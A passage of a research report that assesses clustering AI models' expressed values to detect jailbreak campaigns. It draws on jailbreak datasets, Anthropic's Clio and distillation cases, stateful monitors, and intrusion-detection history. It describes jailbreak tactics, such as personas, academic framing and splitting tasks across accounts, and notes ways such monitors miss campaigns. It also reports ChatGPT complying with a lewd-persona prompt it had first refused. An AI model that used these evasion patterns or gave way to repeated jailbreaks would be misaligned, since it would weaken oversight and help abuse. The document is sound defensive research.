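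*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) started from real conversations instead. The researchers took messages from conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public chat collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those that got a harmful reply from a lightly safeguarded model. They identified 35 tactics by examining about 200 of these messages by hand, then had GPT-4 look for those tactics and any new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics in 16,854 prompts, and the researchers merged these uses into 5,688 clusters by comparing embeddings of the tactics' definitions.

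The average prompt used about six tactics, so a single jailbreak can combine a persona with several others. Some of the newly documented tactics would probably push the labels away from "amorality". One puts a content warning before the harmful material, which could lead to a label like "responsibility", and another hides the harm in humour. These users might have fooled a value detector even if they weren't trying to. The collection probably underrepresents dry technical requests, because it includes only conversations that the moderation tool flagged.

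The largest count comes from Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They combined six public datasets, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and attacks from the 2023 and 2024 DEF CON hacker conferences. Of 2.22 million conversations, they classified 36,288 (1.6%) as successful jailbreaks and 73,941 (3.3%) as unsuccessful ones.

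Those numbers depend heavily on how a successful jailbreak was defined. Software scored the text for toxicity, and a conversation counted if both the user and the model were toxic, whatever the user intended. The 1.6% therefore mixes persona jailbreaks with harmless fiction, such as a scene with a foul-mouthed villain, and leaves out most technical jailbreaks, such as a polite request for exploit code that gets a polite answer. A detector based on "dominance" would make roughly the same mistake.

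Creo and colleagues also found that jailbreaks were barely more complex than ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary and readability, so writing style won't help the detector. In WildChat, the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, although users' messages were as toxic as before. If that trend has continued, the most blatant persona replies may now be rarer than these collections suggest.

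Newer work often reuses older attacks and tactics. *JailMeter* (2026) takes some of its handwritten attacks from Shen and colleagues' collection, and *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) describes a synthetic dataset built from WildTeaming's tactics. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that well-publicised styles dominate such collections, and that encoded requests and combinations of instructions may be underrepresented.

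Two 2026 datasets are more current, but they were built for testing and training, so their proportions don't describe real traffic. The largest group among the 48,339 jailbreak conversations in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers* puts a harmful request in a legitimate-sounding context. If that context is academic, the reply may well express "academic rigor". An October 2026 benchmark by Maple, Yucel and colleagues applied known attacks to 264 harmful requests on eight open-weight models. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, with the largest increases for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack, possibly because they refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Replies from models like those to well-known jailbreaks would mostly express "ethical boundaries".

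A direct test would be fairly easy because Huang and colleagues published their labelling prompt. A researcher could run known jailbreaks of each kind on a current model, label the replies with that prompt, and count how many get an undesirable value. Until someone does this, most of the signals in this table are inferences, except for the values in refusals, which Huang and colleagues observed.

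| Jailbreak kind | Expected value signal | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| Persona or role-play | "Dominance" or "amorality", if the character's attitude carries into the reply | Villains in fiction, games, debate practice |
| Academic or other respectable framing | "Academic rigor", "thoroughness" | Real research and teaching |
| Technical content | "Thoroughness", "technical excellence", or nothing if the filter removes the conversation | Programming, chemistry homework, security work |
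| Request inside a structured format | "Clarity", "efficiency" | Forms and data processing |
| Failed attempt | "Harm prevention", "ethical boundaries" | Legitimate requests that the model refuses, authorised red-teaming |
| Success after a refusal | "Harm prevention" mixed with ordinary helpful values | A user who rephrases a request that the model misunderstood |

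## Has clustering of conversations found coordinated abuse in practice?

Anthropic has used clustering to find several networks of abusive accounts. It grouped the conversations by what users asked Claude to do rather than by the values in Claude's replies, so these cases are only indirect evidence that clustering by values would work.

### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, the tool behind the best-documented cases, turns a large set of conversations into a map that an analyst can browse. According to the *Clio* paper, it works in five steps:

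1. A model reads each conversation and records attributes called facets, such as the language and what the user wanted. Ordinary code handles simple facets, such as the number of turns.
2. Clio converts one of the written facets, usually a short summary of the request, to an embedding.
3. k-means sorts the conversations into groups. A large dataset may need thousands of them.
4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and gives the group a title and description.
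5. A model and k-means together arrange the groups into a hierarchy. Analysts can colour the map by another facet, such as the share of refusals, or check how fast a group is growing.

For instance, one user in the WildChat collection asked for a caption for a short video about why local businesses should use video marketing. Clio put the request in a group about social media captions. That group was part of a larger one about social media content, which was in turn part of one about digital marketing.

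Clio clusters the conversations themselves, whereas the value study clustered labels. If a thousand accounts send nearly the same request, their conversations become a thousand points close together, and k-means is likely to give them their own group. A campaign of five conversations is too small to have this effect and will probably be grouped with unrelated conversations.

Which conversations are grouped together also depends on the question the model answers about each one in the first step. If it summarises the topic, a jailbreak about chemistry will land near chemistry homework. The designers mention another question, "What is the user's prompting style?", which might group attacks that use the same trick on different subjects. Expressed values would be another facet to cluster on.

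For ordinary research, Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts. Anthropic drops that rule for safety investigations and lets a small number of authorised staff trace groups back to accounts. Huang and colleagues could not keep groups from so few accounts or identify the accounts behind a group.

### What the 94% test measured

To test Clio, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages about 20 everyday subjects, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without access to the list of subjects, then used the list to match each cluster to a subject. This placed 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with about 5% for random guessing.

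They repeated the test with 19,488 conversations on 18 concerning subjects, such as making illegal drugs, and accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse, and partly to overlap between subjects that are hard to distinguish, such as "fringe conspiracy theories" and "pseudoscientific health practices".

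Neither figure is a detection rate. The everyday subjects had about 970 conversations each on average, so the test contained nothing rare. If 20 of the 19,476 conversations had belonged to a campaign and Clio had misplaced every one, the score would have dropped by only 0.1 percentage points. The test also measured sorting by topic, not detection of coordination. A tool that sorted topics perfectly could still group a ring of fake accounts asking for recipes with ordinary users asking for recipes.

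In a smaller check that is more relevant to abuse, human reviewers compared Clio's summaries with 200 conversations, half of them random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. When Clio's summary of a long conversation left something out, it usually kept the more harmful requests. This is encouraging, although Anthropic's existing tools had already flagged the second group.

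### Three networks of abusive accounts

The Clio researchers describe three cases in which a suspicious cluster led Anthropic to remove accounts.

One large cluster contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, so a classifier that judged one conversation at a time would have found no violation. When staff looked into the accounts, they found an automated network using the free version of Claude to produce spam. Anthropic's rules prohibit this kind of coordinated abuse.

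Another large cluster contained sexually explicit role-play that many accounts had started with the same complex prompt structure. Anthropic prohibits this content but doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation. It says it removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

In the remaining case, heavy traffic from several accounts suggested policy violations. The account owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

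Repetition across accounts revealed the keyword and role-play networks, and heavy traffic from a few accounts revealed the resellers. The researchers say several of the attempts used formats that simple text matching would have missed, which is the best argument here for clustering by meaning. But the researchers built the tool and chose these three successes themselves, and they don't report how many accounts were involved, how long the networks had been running, or how many other suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent.

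The role-play network comes closest to a jailbreak campaign. The researchers don't call its prompt a jailbreak, but coordinated accounts reused an elaborate prompt to get prohibited content, which is very nearly the definition. Value labels might have picked up some of this activity, since Huang and colleagues found "sexual exploitation" among their rare labels. But the conversations might equally have been labelled "creativity" or "playfulness". Even the right label would have grouped them with explicit role-play from unconnected users, whereas the shared prompt structure set the network apart.

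Anthropic has also narrowed the traffic before clustering it. Before the 2024 US elections, it used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics and voting and Clio to group them, and staff reviewed the groups. Many were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Others led to further Clio runs and some manual reading. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules forbid. Narrowing helps because a network too small to notice in all of Claude's traffic may be visible in the traffic about one subject, but it requires knowing which subject to look at.

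Anthropic still used Clio in the misuse cases it published in March 2025, which included a business running political influence networks for several clients. It credits Clio, classifiers and hierarchical summarization, its technique of summarizing summaries. It doesn't say what each contributed, so the case shows that clustering helped investigators but not that clustering first detected the operation.

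### What Clio can miss

Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so its designers say it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. One person who jailbreaks a model once to get help with a weapon would not form a cluster. The designers also warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. If an analyst finds no suspicious clusters, there may be no campaign, or the campaign may be in a cluster whose title doesn't suggest abuse.

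Several of the weaknesses they list would affect small campaigns most. K-means has trouble with rare topics, and a model may give a mixed group a vague title that hides the part worth reading. When titles for flagged content were faulty in the manual review, they usually named the harm too generically. Two or more groups may also describe the same behaviour, so a campaign could be split between them and look smaller than it is. The designers found that conversations form a continuous spread rather than separate clumps, so the borders k-means draws are somewhat arbitrary.

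Intent is harder to identify, because a user may describe a harmful project as something else or divide it between models from different companies so that none of them has the whole conversation. Because of these problems, Anthropic treats clusters as leads for people to investigate and takes no automatic action based on them alone.

### Looking for jailbreaks in public chat logs

*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built specifically to find jailbreaks that users have kept private, whereas Clio was built for traffic in general. An analyst first filters a collection of conversations, for example by model, language or whether OpenAI's moderation tool flagged them. The software then makes one embedding from all the user's messages in each conversation and plots the conversations on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together. It also plots 666 known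 jailbreak prompts, so the analyst can see whether a suspicious group lies near a known attack.

The border of each region on the map shows how often jailbreaks there succeeded. A jailbreak counts as successful if the moderation tool flagged at least one of the model's replies. The analyst can select a region, read its conversations and compare any message with the five most similar known jailbreaks.

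In the first case study, a safety researcher filtered the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection to 399 flagged English conversations with GPT-4. One region had keywords such as "mature" and "discretion", and 25 of its 28 conversations (89%) counted as successful jailbreaks. Many began similarly. The researcher opened one in which the user asked for a content warning and set up a fictional scene, and the moderation tool flagged the replies from the sixth turn onward. The prompt was not among the 666 known jailbreak prompts, but the researcher later found it in an earlier paper.

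The filter removed conversations that the moderation tool hadn't flagged, and the same tool then decided what counted as a success, so the 89% is not a measure of precision. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect subtle jailbreaks that escape the moderation tools.

In the second case study, a researcher looked for users who got past a refusal by searching WildChat for conversations in which the first reply was short and contained a word like "sorry" or "cannot", and a later reply was flagged. The search returned 503 conversations. In one part of the map, many users had opened with the same greeting and told ChatGPT to become a lewd character. ChatGPT refused one of them, then complied when the user pasted the same prompt again.

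Nine language-model researchers tried the tool. All nine found jailbreak prompts, and eight agreed that the tool made such prompts easy to find. But Jin and colleagues didn't measure how many jailbreaks the testers missed or how much harmless material they had to read. Jin and colleagues point out that anonymous public platforms tend to have more jailbreak attempts than commercial ones, so the search was easier than it would be for a company. Neither case study shows whether the people using a repeated prompt were connected.

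### Campaigns that Anthropic traced through accounts

The largest account networks that Anthropic has disclosed were copying Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Illicit distillation means doing it covertly and on a huge scale with someone else's model, often through fake accounts.

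Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese AI companies together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Clues that Anthropic disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; request metadata led to specific researchers |
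| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; the timing fitted the company's public product plans |

Most of these clues concern who sent the requests and when. The content mattered too, but mainly because so many requests were alike. Anthropic gives an example prompt, similar to ones it saw, that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete, transparent reasoning. Anyone might write such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

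Value clustering would probably have missed this, because even millions of replies to the data-analyst prompt might look like an increase in ordinary data analysis.

Some distillation is also a jailbreak campaign in the strict sense, because Claude has safeguards meant to keep its detailed reasoning from being copied. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract that reasoning. Most failed, and the company then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked. Because every trial request was different, the trial would have been hard to find by searching for repeated wording, but clustering might have grouped the requests by their shared purpose. The larger campaign should have been much easier to spot because it reused the same few techniques.

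The biggest operation in that report came from Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Its software added a fixed prompt to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between tags before answering. The operation peaked at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

Alibaba had a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, disguised with home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the same resellers serve several companies. An analyst who found the accounts through their shared infrastructure could therefore have mistaken three customers for one.

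Anthropic discloses little about how it found these campaigns. It says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to identify accounts connected to resellers, and has classifiers trained to recognise extraction attempts. It then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts so that it can act against the whole operation rather than one account at a time. It doesn't mention clustering in this context or give a false-positive rate. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation attacks on their own models.

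The same report includes a network of fake dating apps, where the harm depended even less on what Claude said in any one reply. The operators used Claude to keep up conversations as thousands of invented people, and their software tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot. They kept their access through many throwaway organisations, and most of the accounts were tied to Chinese reseller networks. Anthropic says it often shuts down such accounts through its general measures against account abuse. A value detector would have had to work from flirtatious messages, where a value such as "warmth" would be weak evidence of abuse.

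### Clustering live traffic

Clio and JailbreakHunter analyze past conversations. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, attackers divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic identified the operation later by combining evidence from separate sessions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to combine such evidence automatically, while an attack was still going on.

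In their system, a model first gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The software then makes an embedding of the request and its context and compares it with the centres of existing clusters. The request joins the nearest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one. Comparing the embedding with a limited number of centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

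The system records the most suspicious requests in each cluster. When enough moderately suspicious requests build up in a cluster, or when a single request looks bad by itself, another model reads the related requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of requests never reach this slower step.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns in harmless traffic, with each campaign spread over many accounts. They compared their system with a standard monitor that checks one conversation at a time. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

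| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times the attack traffic | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the attack traffic | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

These are measured detection and false-positive rates, which none of the company cases provide. Clustering gave a useful but modest improvement over the standard monitor in both settings. However, a false-positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 interruptions among 27,200 harmless conversations. The researchers found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and attacks on a real service are likely to be far rarer than one conversation in a hundred.

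The result most relevant to jailbreaks came from a separate exercise in which six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, using 1,159 user IDs. Brown and colleagues had designed the system to detect hacking tasks split between accounts, and were surprised that it also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. The attackers kept reusing variants of a trick after switching IDs, and the system flagged them more often as related attempts built up in other sessions. Extra text within a single conversation helped detection at first, then stopped making a difference.

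Those jailbreaks presented the task as routine code review or debugging, so value labels would probably have missed them. But the requests were similar enough for clustering to group them together.

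## What did computer intrusion detection learn about looking for anomalies?

Intrusion detection software watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in. Since about 1980, people in this field have searched for attackers by looking for unusual behaviour. Researchers have tried most of the ideas behind value clustering, including profiles of normal behaviour, clustering without examples of attacks, and searches for accounts that act alike. Many of their detectors did well in papers but worked less well on real networks, though one found more than two million malicious accounts in a month.

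### Profiles of normal behaviour

Large computers of the 1970s kept audit trails, records of who ran which jobs and used which files. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), the security consultant James P. Anderson proposed searching these records for signs of misuse. He assumed that each measure of computer use has a "normal" range, so security staff could look into anything outside it. He measured use by the job or session, which has a clear beginning and end, much like a conversation with a chatbot.

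Anderson ranked inside attackers by how hard they would be to detect. A masquerader, who uses someone else's account, is the easiest to detect because their habits differ from the owner's. A legitimate user who abuses their own access is harder, since the abuse can look like normal work. A clandestine user, who can keep their activity out of the records, is the hardest. Someone who gets exploit code from a model by describing the task as routine debugging resembles Anderson's legitimate user.

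Anderson expected that comparing jobs that used the same set of files would work better than comparing all of one user's jobs. An AI company could likewise compare conversations about the same task, since the value "dominance" is much more unusual in tax advice than in a fantasy game.

Anderson also imagined a security office following 50 to 100 cases at a time, some of them picked at random. Random picks would help an AI company because only they can reveal jailbreaks with ordinary labels. If jailbreaks are rare, the company would need a great many random picks.

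In 1987 the computer scientist Dorothy Denning turned the idea into a general model. Her system would keep a statistical profile of each user, covering measures such as failed logins, and report an anomaly when new activity didn't fit. One version uses the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how much a number usually varies. It raises an alarm when a measure is more than d standard deviations from its mean. A rule called Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this can happen by chance:

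P(|X − mean| ≥ d × standard deviation) ≤ 1 / d²

With d set to 4, the limit is 1/16, or 6.25%, whatever the distribution looks like.

Suppose that "dominance" appears in 31 conversations in an average week, with a standard deviation of 6. The alarm would go off above 55, so a campaign that added 25 conversations to an average week would trigger it. But Huang and colleagues found 3,307 labels. If each had its own weekly profile, Chebyshev's inequality would allow up to 207 chance alarms a week. If the counts followed a bell curve, there would be about one every five weeks. Counts of rare labels don't follow a bell curve, so a company would have to collect many weeks of data before it knew how much to trust an alarm on "dominance".

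### Normal sequences

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead of users because programs are less erratic than people. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things such as open a file.

Here is a simplified version. Suppose a program normally makes one of these two series of calls:

- open, read, write, close
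- open, read, read, write, close

The detector slides a window three calls wide along each series and stores each three-call sequence, such as "open, read, write" and "read, write, close". When the program later makes the calls "open, read, execute, close", both windows are new, so the detector reports a mismatch.

Forrest and colleagues found in early experiments that this definition of "normal" was stable for standard Unix programs. It also let them detect several common intrusions involving sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which prints files.

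Stability is much easier to achieve for sendmail than for a general chatbot, because sendmail runs the same code to do the same job. Some uses of a language model, such as an airline's help desk, are closer to sendmail in this respect. Value clustering would probably work better inside one narrow product like this than across all of Claude.ai, because there is almost no innocent reason for a help desk model to express "amorality".

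This detector also uses the order of the calls. "Read" and "execute" might both be normal for a program, but not one after the other. A single list of values for each conversation loses most of the information about order. If a company labelled each reply separately, it could look for "harm prevention" followed by "thoroughness" on the same subject, which might mean that a user got past a refusal.

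### Clustering traffic that nobody has labelled

The closest precedent for value clustering is a method Leonid Portnoy developed at Columbia University in his undergraduate thesis, *Intrusion detection with unlabeled data using clustering* (2000). He published a paper on it the next year with Eleazar Eskin and Salvatore Stolfo. Like signature detection, a classifier trained on labelled examples usually misses new kinds of attack, and labelling network traffic by hand is slow. Portnoy wanted a detector that could learn from unlabelled traffic that included some attacks.

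This is possible only under two assumptions, which the survey *Understanding Modern Intrusion Detection Systems* (2017) attributes to the 2001 paper. Attacks must be a very small percentage of the traffic, and they must differ statistically from normal traffic. If both are true, attacks should end up in small clusters away from everything else.

The method works like this:

1. Describe each network connection as a list of numbers, such as how long it lasted and how much data it carried.
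2. Rescale each number by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a feature measured in thousands of bytes would swamp one measured in seconds.
3. Go through the connections one at a time. If the nearest cluster centre is within a fixed distance, add the connection to that cluster. If not, start a new cluster.
4. Label a chosen share of the clusters, starting with the largest, as normal. Label the rest as attacks.
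5. Give each new connection the label of the nearest cluster.

Unlike k-means, this procedure doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, so it is less likely to bury a rare group. In the earlier example where k-means buried two sinister labels among fifty ordinary ones, the Columbia method with a fixed distance of 1 would give the sinister labels their own cluster. But if the distance is too large, attacks join normal clusters, and if it is too small, harmless traffic splits into many small clusters that look like attacks.

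Portnoy, Eskin and Stolfo tested the method on the KDD Cup 1999 dataset, which contains about 4.9 million connections from a simulated network. The method detected 40% to 55% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1.3% to 2.3%.

The Columbia detector found about half the attacks without any labelled examples, which is impressive. On the 308,210 conversations in the value study, the same false-positive rate would mean flagging roughly 4,000 to 7,100 harmless ones, even though the rate sounds low. Stefan Axelsson had already argued in 1999 that when attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Even if clustered values worked as well as the Columbia detector, a company would need another way to narrow down the results before anyone read them.

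The Columbia group also developed versions that don't depend on the size of a cluster. *Methods of unsupervised anomaly detection using a geometric framework*, a patent (Arnold, Eskin and colleagues, 2016), describes representing each record as a point in a mathematical space and looking for points in sparse regions. This would help detect a strange label that has no near-synonyms, but it would also flag harmless but unusual labels, since one like "filial piety" may have few neighbours too.

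### When the attack is the largest group

A large campaign can break the assumption that attacks are rare. Leung and Leckie (2005), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Network Intrusion Detection*, give the example of a bandwidth denial-of-service attack, in which attackers send so much traffic that a network can't serve its real users. Such an attack can produce about as many connections as normal use, so a detector that looks for rare events has difficulty detecting it.

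About 80% of the connections in the full KDD Cup dataset are attacks, mostly floods of this sort. Portnoy, Eskin and Stolfo had to filter their training data until attacks made up only 1% to 1.5% of it. Their results therefore show how the method performs when attacks are rare, as it assumes, but a company can't guarantee that attacks are rare in its own traffic.

Here is an invented example with conversations instead of connections. The detector labels the three largest of five clusters as normal.

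| Cluster | Before the campaign grows | Label | After the campaign grows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding help | 5,000 | Normal | 5,000 | Normal |
| Recipes | 3,000 | Normal | 3,000 | Normal |
| Essay feedback | 1,800 | Normal | 1,800 | Attack |
| Beekeeping | 40 | Attack | 40 | Attack |
| Jailbreak campaign | 10 | Attack | 2,500 | Normal |

The detector flags a campaign of ten conversations, along with some harmless conversations from beekeepers. If the campaign has 2,500 conversations, the detector treats it as normal because it is so common, even though the attacker hasn't tried to hide. It instead flags students who want feedback on their essays.

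Jailbreak campaigns can generate a lot of traffic, as Alibaba's copying of Claude did. A company that clusters the values a model expresses should never assume a group is harmless because it is large, and should pay attention to groups that have grown quickly.

Some later detectors flagged a cluster if it was far from the others and unusually large or small. This helps with floods of attack traffic, but only if the attack differs from normal traffic. If a campaign's replies all express values like "thorough" and "clear", they will be grouped near ordinary replies, however many there are.

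Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2021) compared many detectors in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detectors to Detect Intrusions in the Current Threat Landscape* and found that attacks with unstable, distributed or non-repeatable behaviour were harder to detect. Their examples include worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, and botnets, networks of hijacked computers under one person's control. A jailbreak campaign that uses many accounts and keeps rewording its prompts has much in common with these attacks, so testing a value detector on simple, repeated attacks would probably overstate its performance.

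### Test data that made detectors look good

The KDD Cup data came from a test that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The laboratory simulated a network, generated harmless traffic on it and added attacks. It ran another test in 1999. Many researchers relied on this simulated data for years because real traffic contains private information that organisations won't release.

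McHugh, in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), called the evaluations a monumental undertaking but thought some of the methods might have biased the results. He objected in particular that the evaluators had published relatively little about how they validated the data. Validation matters most for measuring false alarms. Real networks carry a lot of harmless junk, such as malformed messages from faulty software, which an anomaly detector is likely to flag. If the simulated traffic contained too little of this junk, a detector could have a low false-positive rate in the test and a much higher one on a real network.

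In 2003, Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan found a more embarrassing problem with the 1999 data. Every packet of internet data has a counter that limits how far it can travel. The values 126 and 253 appeared only in attack traffic, while most of the harmless traffic had 127 or 254. This difference was an accident of how the laboratory had set up the simulation. A detector could score well by checking the counter, without learning anything about attacks.

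A test of value clustering could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher mixes jailbreaks from a 2023 forum with harmless conversations from 2026, the detector might tell them apart only because the jailbreaks came from an older model that usually expressed different values. To avoid this, the researcher should run both sets of requests on the same model and include plenty of harmless requests that look bad, such as writing a villain's dialogue or practicing for a debate.

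### Unusual is not malicious

Better test data wouldn't have solved the deeper problem that an anomaly detector measures how unusual something is, while its owner wants to know whether it is an attack. This table shows how the two differ.

| | Harmless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Usual on a network | Reading email | An employee copying files they may open, to sell them |
| Unusual on a network | A scientist sending a huge dataset at 3 a.m. | A sudden flood of traffic |
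| Usual in a model's replies | "Thoroughness" in homework help | "Thoroughness" in exploit code |
| Unusual in a model's replies | "Filial piety" in family advice | "Amorality" from a jailbroken persona |

An anomaly detector can separate the usual rows from the unusual ones. The company needs to separate the columns.

Gates and Taylor, in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006), traced part of the confusion to Denning's model. She had written about people using a single computer, and later researchers applied her assumptions almost unaltered to whole networks. Gates and Taylor questioned whether those assumptions still held. Attacks may not be rare, because a computer connected to the internet receives hostile probes all the time. Traffic without attacks, which many detectors need for training, may be impossible to find. They also doubted that everyone agrees on what is malicious.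 A company might forbid file-sharing software that a university allows, just as one AI company may ban explicit role-play that another sells. A list of undesirable values has to follow each service's rules, because no clustering algorithm can work those rules out from the traffic.

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why organisations so rarely used the many machine-learning anomaly detectors that researchers had published. Their paper, *Outside the Closed World*, compares intrusion detection with jobs that machine learning does well, such as recommending books by finding customers with similar tastes, or filtering spam after training on many examples of both spam and ordinary email. Both jobs involve finding things that resemble earlier examples, whereas an anomaly detector has to recognise an attack because it resembles nothing in its training data. It can do that only if the training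 data cover practically everything harmless. The title calls this condition a "closed world", and real networks don't meet it.

Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation, so a recommender can be useful at error rates that would make an intrusion detector worthless. Customers can ignore a bad recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and too many of them can make analysts stop trusting the system. A missed attack can do serious damage.

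Normal network traffic also varies more than researchers had expected. The amount of data and the mix of programs using the network can change greatly over a few hours, even without an attack. Sommer and Paxson suggested that adding up traffic over longer periods can smooth out some of this variation. Weekly totals of value labels would be steadier than daily ones, but they might hide a campaign that lasted only an afternoon.

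Sommer and Paxson called the difference between "unusual" and "malicious" a semantic gap. An analyst who is told only that a machine's web traffic doesn't match its profile has to find out what happened almost from scratch. Value labels have an advantage because a person can read them. "Amorality, in 40 conversations about chemistry" is a much better lead than a high anomaly score, but the analyst must still read some of the conversations to learn whether anyone did anything wrong.

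*Network Anomaly Detection Track Record in Real Life?* (Security Boulevard, 2018) gives a harsher view from industry, based on its writer's long-held impression that no true anomaly-based network detector had ever succeeded commercially or operationally. It acknowledges some small successes, such as detecting port scans, in which someone tries one entrance to a computer after another. This is one person's impression, but it fits what Sommer and Paxson observed eight years earlier.

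In *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, Inoue and Somayaji (2007) argued that clever attackers were not the main reason for anomaly detection's disappointing results. Much research at the time concerned mimicry, where an attacker imitates normal behavior, but they considered it no more significant than false positives or the range of attacks a detector could cover. They also warned that designing a detector around mimicry almost inevitably makes it worse in those other respects. A company trying out value clustering should first test it on ordinary traffic and careless attackers, since it may fail on these even if nobody tries to evade it.

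Stanford University course slides that cite both critiques recommend narrowing a detector's scope, classifying known categories instead of looking for outliers, and giving analysts information that speeds up their checks. They also suggest using machine learning to find which features matter, then building a simpler detector from them. In value clustering, the simpler detector would be a watch list of bad values, which analysts could occasionally update from the clusters.

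### BotMiner: communication and activity

The successful detectors looked for more than unusual behaviour. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) aimed to find botnets inside an organisation's network. It defined a botnet as a coordinated group of malicious programs that someone controls through command channels, so it treated infections as unrelated if each hijacked computer received separate orders for a different purpose.

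The system clusters machines in two ways. The communication view records which machines connect to each other. For each pair, it measures connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second over a day, and clusters machines with similar patterns. The activity view logs suspicious behaviour, such as scanning other machines, sending spam or downloading programs, and clusters machines that behave alike.

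Neither view is enough alone. Chat programs and file-sharing software can communicate much as a botnet does, but they don't send spam. Some worms attack other machines but aren't controlled remotely. The activity monitor is also broad by design and logs every program download, harmless or not, so relying on it alone would produce many false positives. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for machines that clustered together in both views.

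One way to measure the agreement between two clusters is their overlap, which is the number of machines in both divided by the number in at least one. Suppose one cluster contains ten machines that are scanning the network, and eight of them are also in a communication cluster of twelve. Fourteen machines are in at least one cluster, so the overlap is 8/14, or about 0.57. If the same eight were instead in a communication cluster of 500 machines that all check the weather, the overlap would be 8/502, or about 0.02. BotMiner gives a machine a higher score when the clusters it belongs to overlap more.

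The researchers tested BotMiner on traffic from eight botnets and ten days of real traffic from a Georgia Tech campus network. It found all eight botnets and more than 99% of the infected machines. On the campus traffic, it wrongly flagged at most about 1% of active machines per day. These results are much better than the Columbia detector's, but the two aren't directly comparable. BotMiner's results are counted in machines, and its task is narrower because it looks only for groups and starts with a list of activities that security staff already consider suspicious.

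An AI company could use the values its model expresses as part of the activity view, and account records as the other view. The value labels could then be fairly loose, as BotMiner's activity logs are, because a domineering reply would be weak evidence of a campaign unless the accounts receiving such replies also had something else in common.

The second view also needn't involve reading anything private. BotMiner's communication view uses the timing and size of connections and ignores their contents. An AI company could similarly compare when accounts are active and how they pay without having anyone read more conversations.

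### SynchroTrap: accounts that act in step

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that applied related reasoning to Facebook and Instagram. It builds on the observation that malicious accounts in a campaign tend to perform similar actions at around the same time. The accounts may be fake or belong to real users whose passwords were stolen.

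Attackers have practical reasons to act this way. A customer who pays for 10,000 likes wants them on a particular page by a particular date. Attackers also have a limited number of internet addresses, so many of their accounts have to share them. They can change the text of a profile for almost nothing, but changing these habits would cost them money.

SynchroTrap treats two actions as matching if they are of the same kind, involve the same thing, such as a page or an internet address, and occur close together in time. It compares accounts in pairs. Suppose one account likes pages P, Q, R and S, and another likes P, Q, R and T within the same few minutes. Three of their five distinct actions match, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The system links pairs whose similarity is high enough and groups the linked accounts into clusters.

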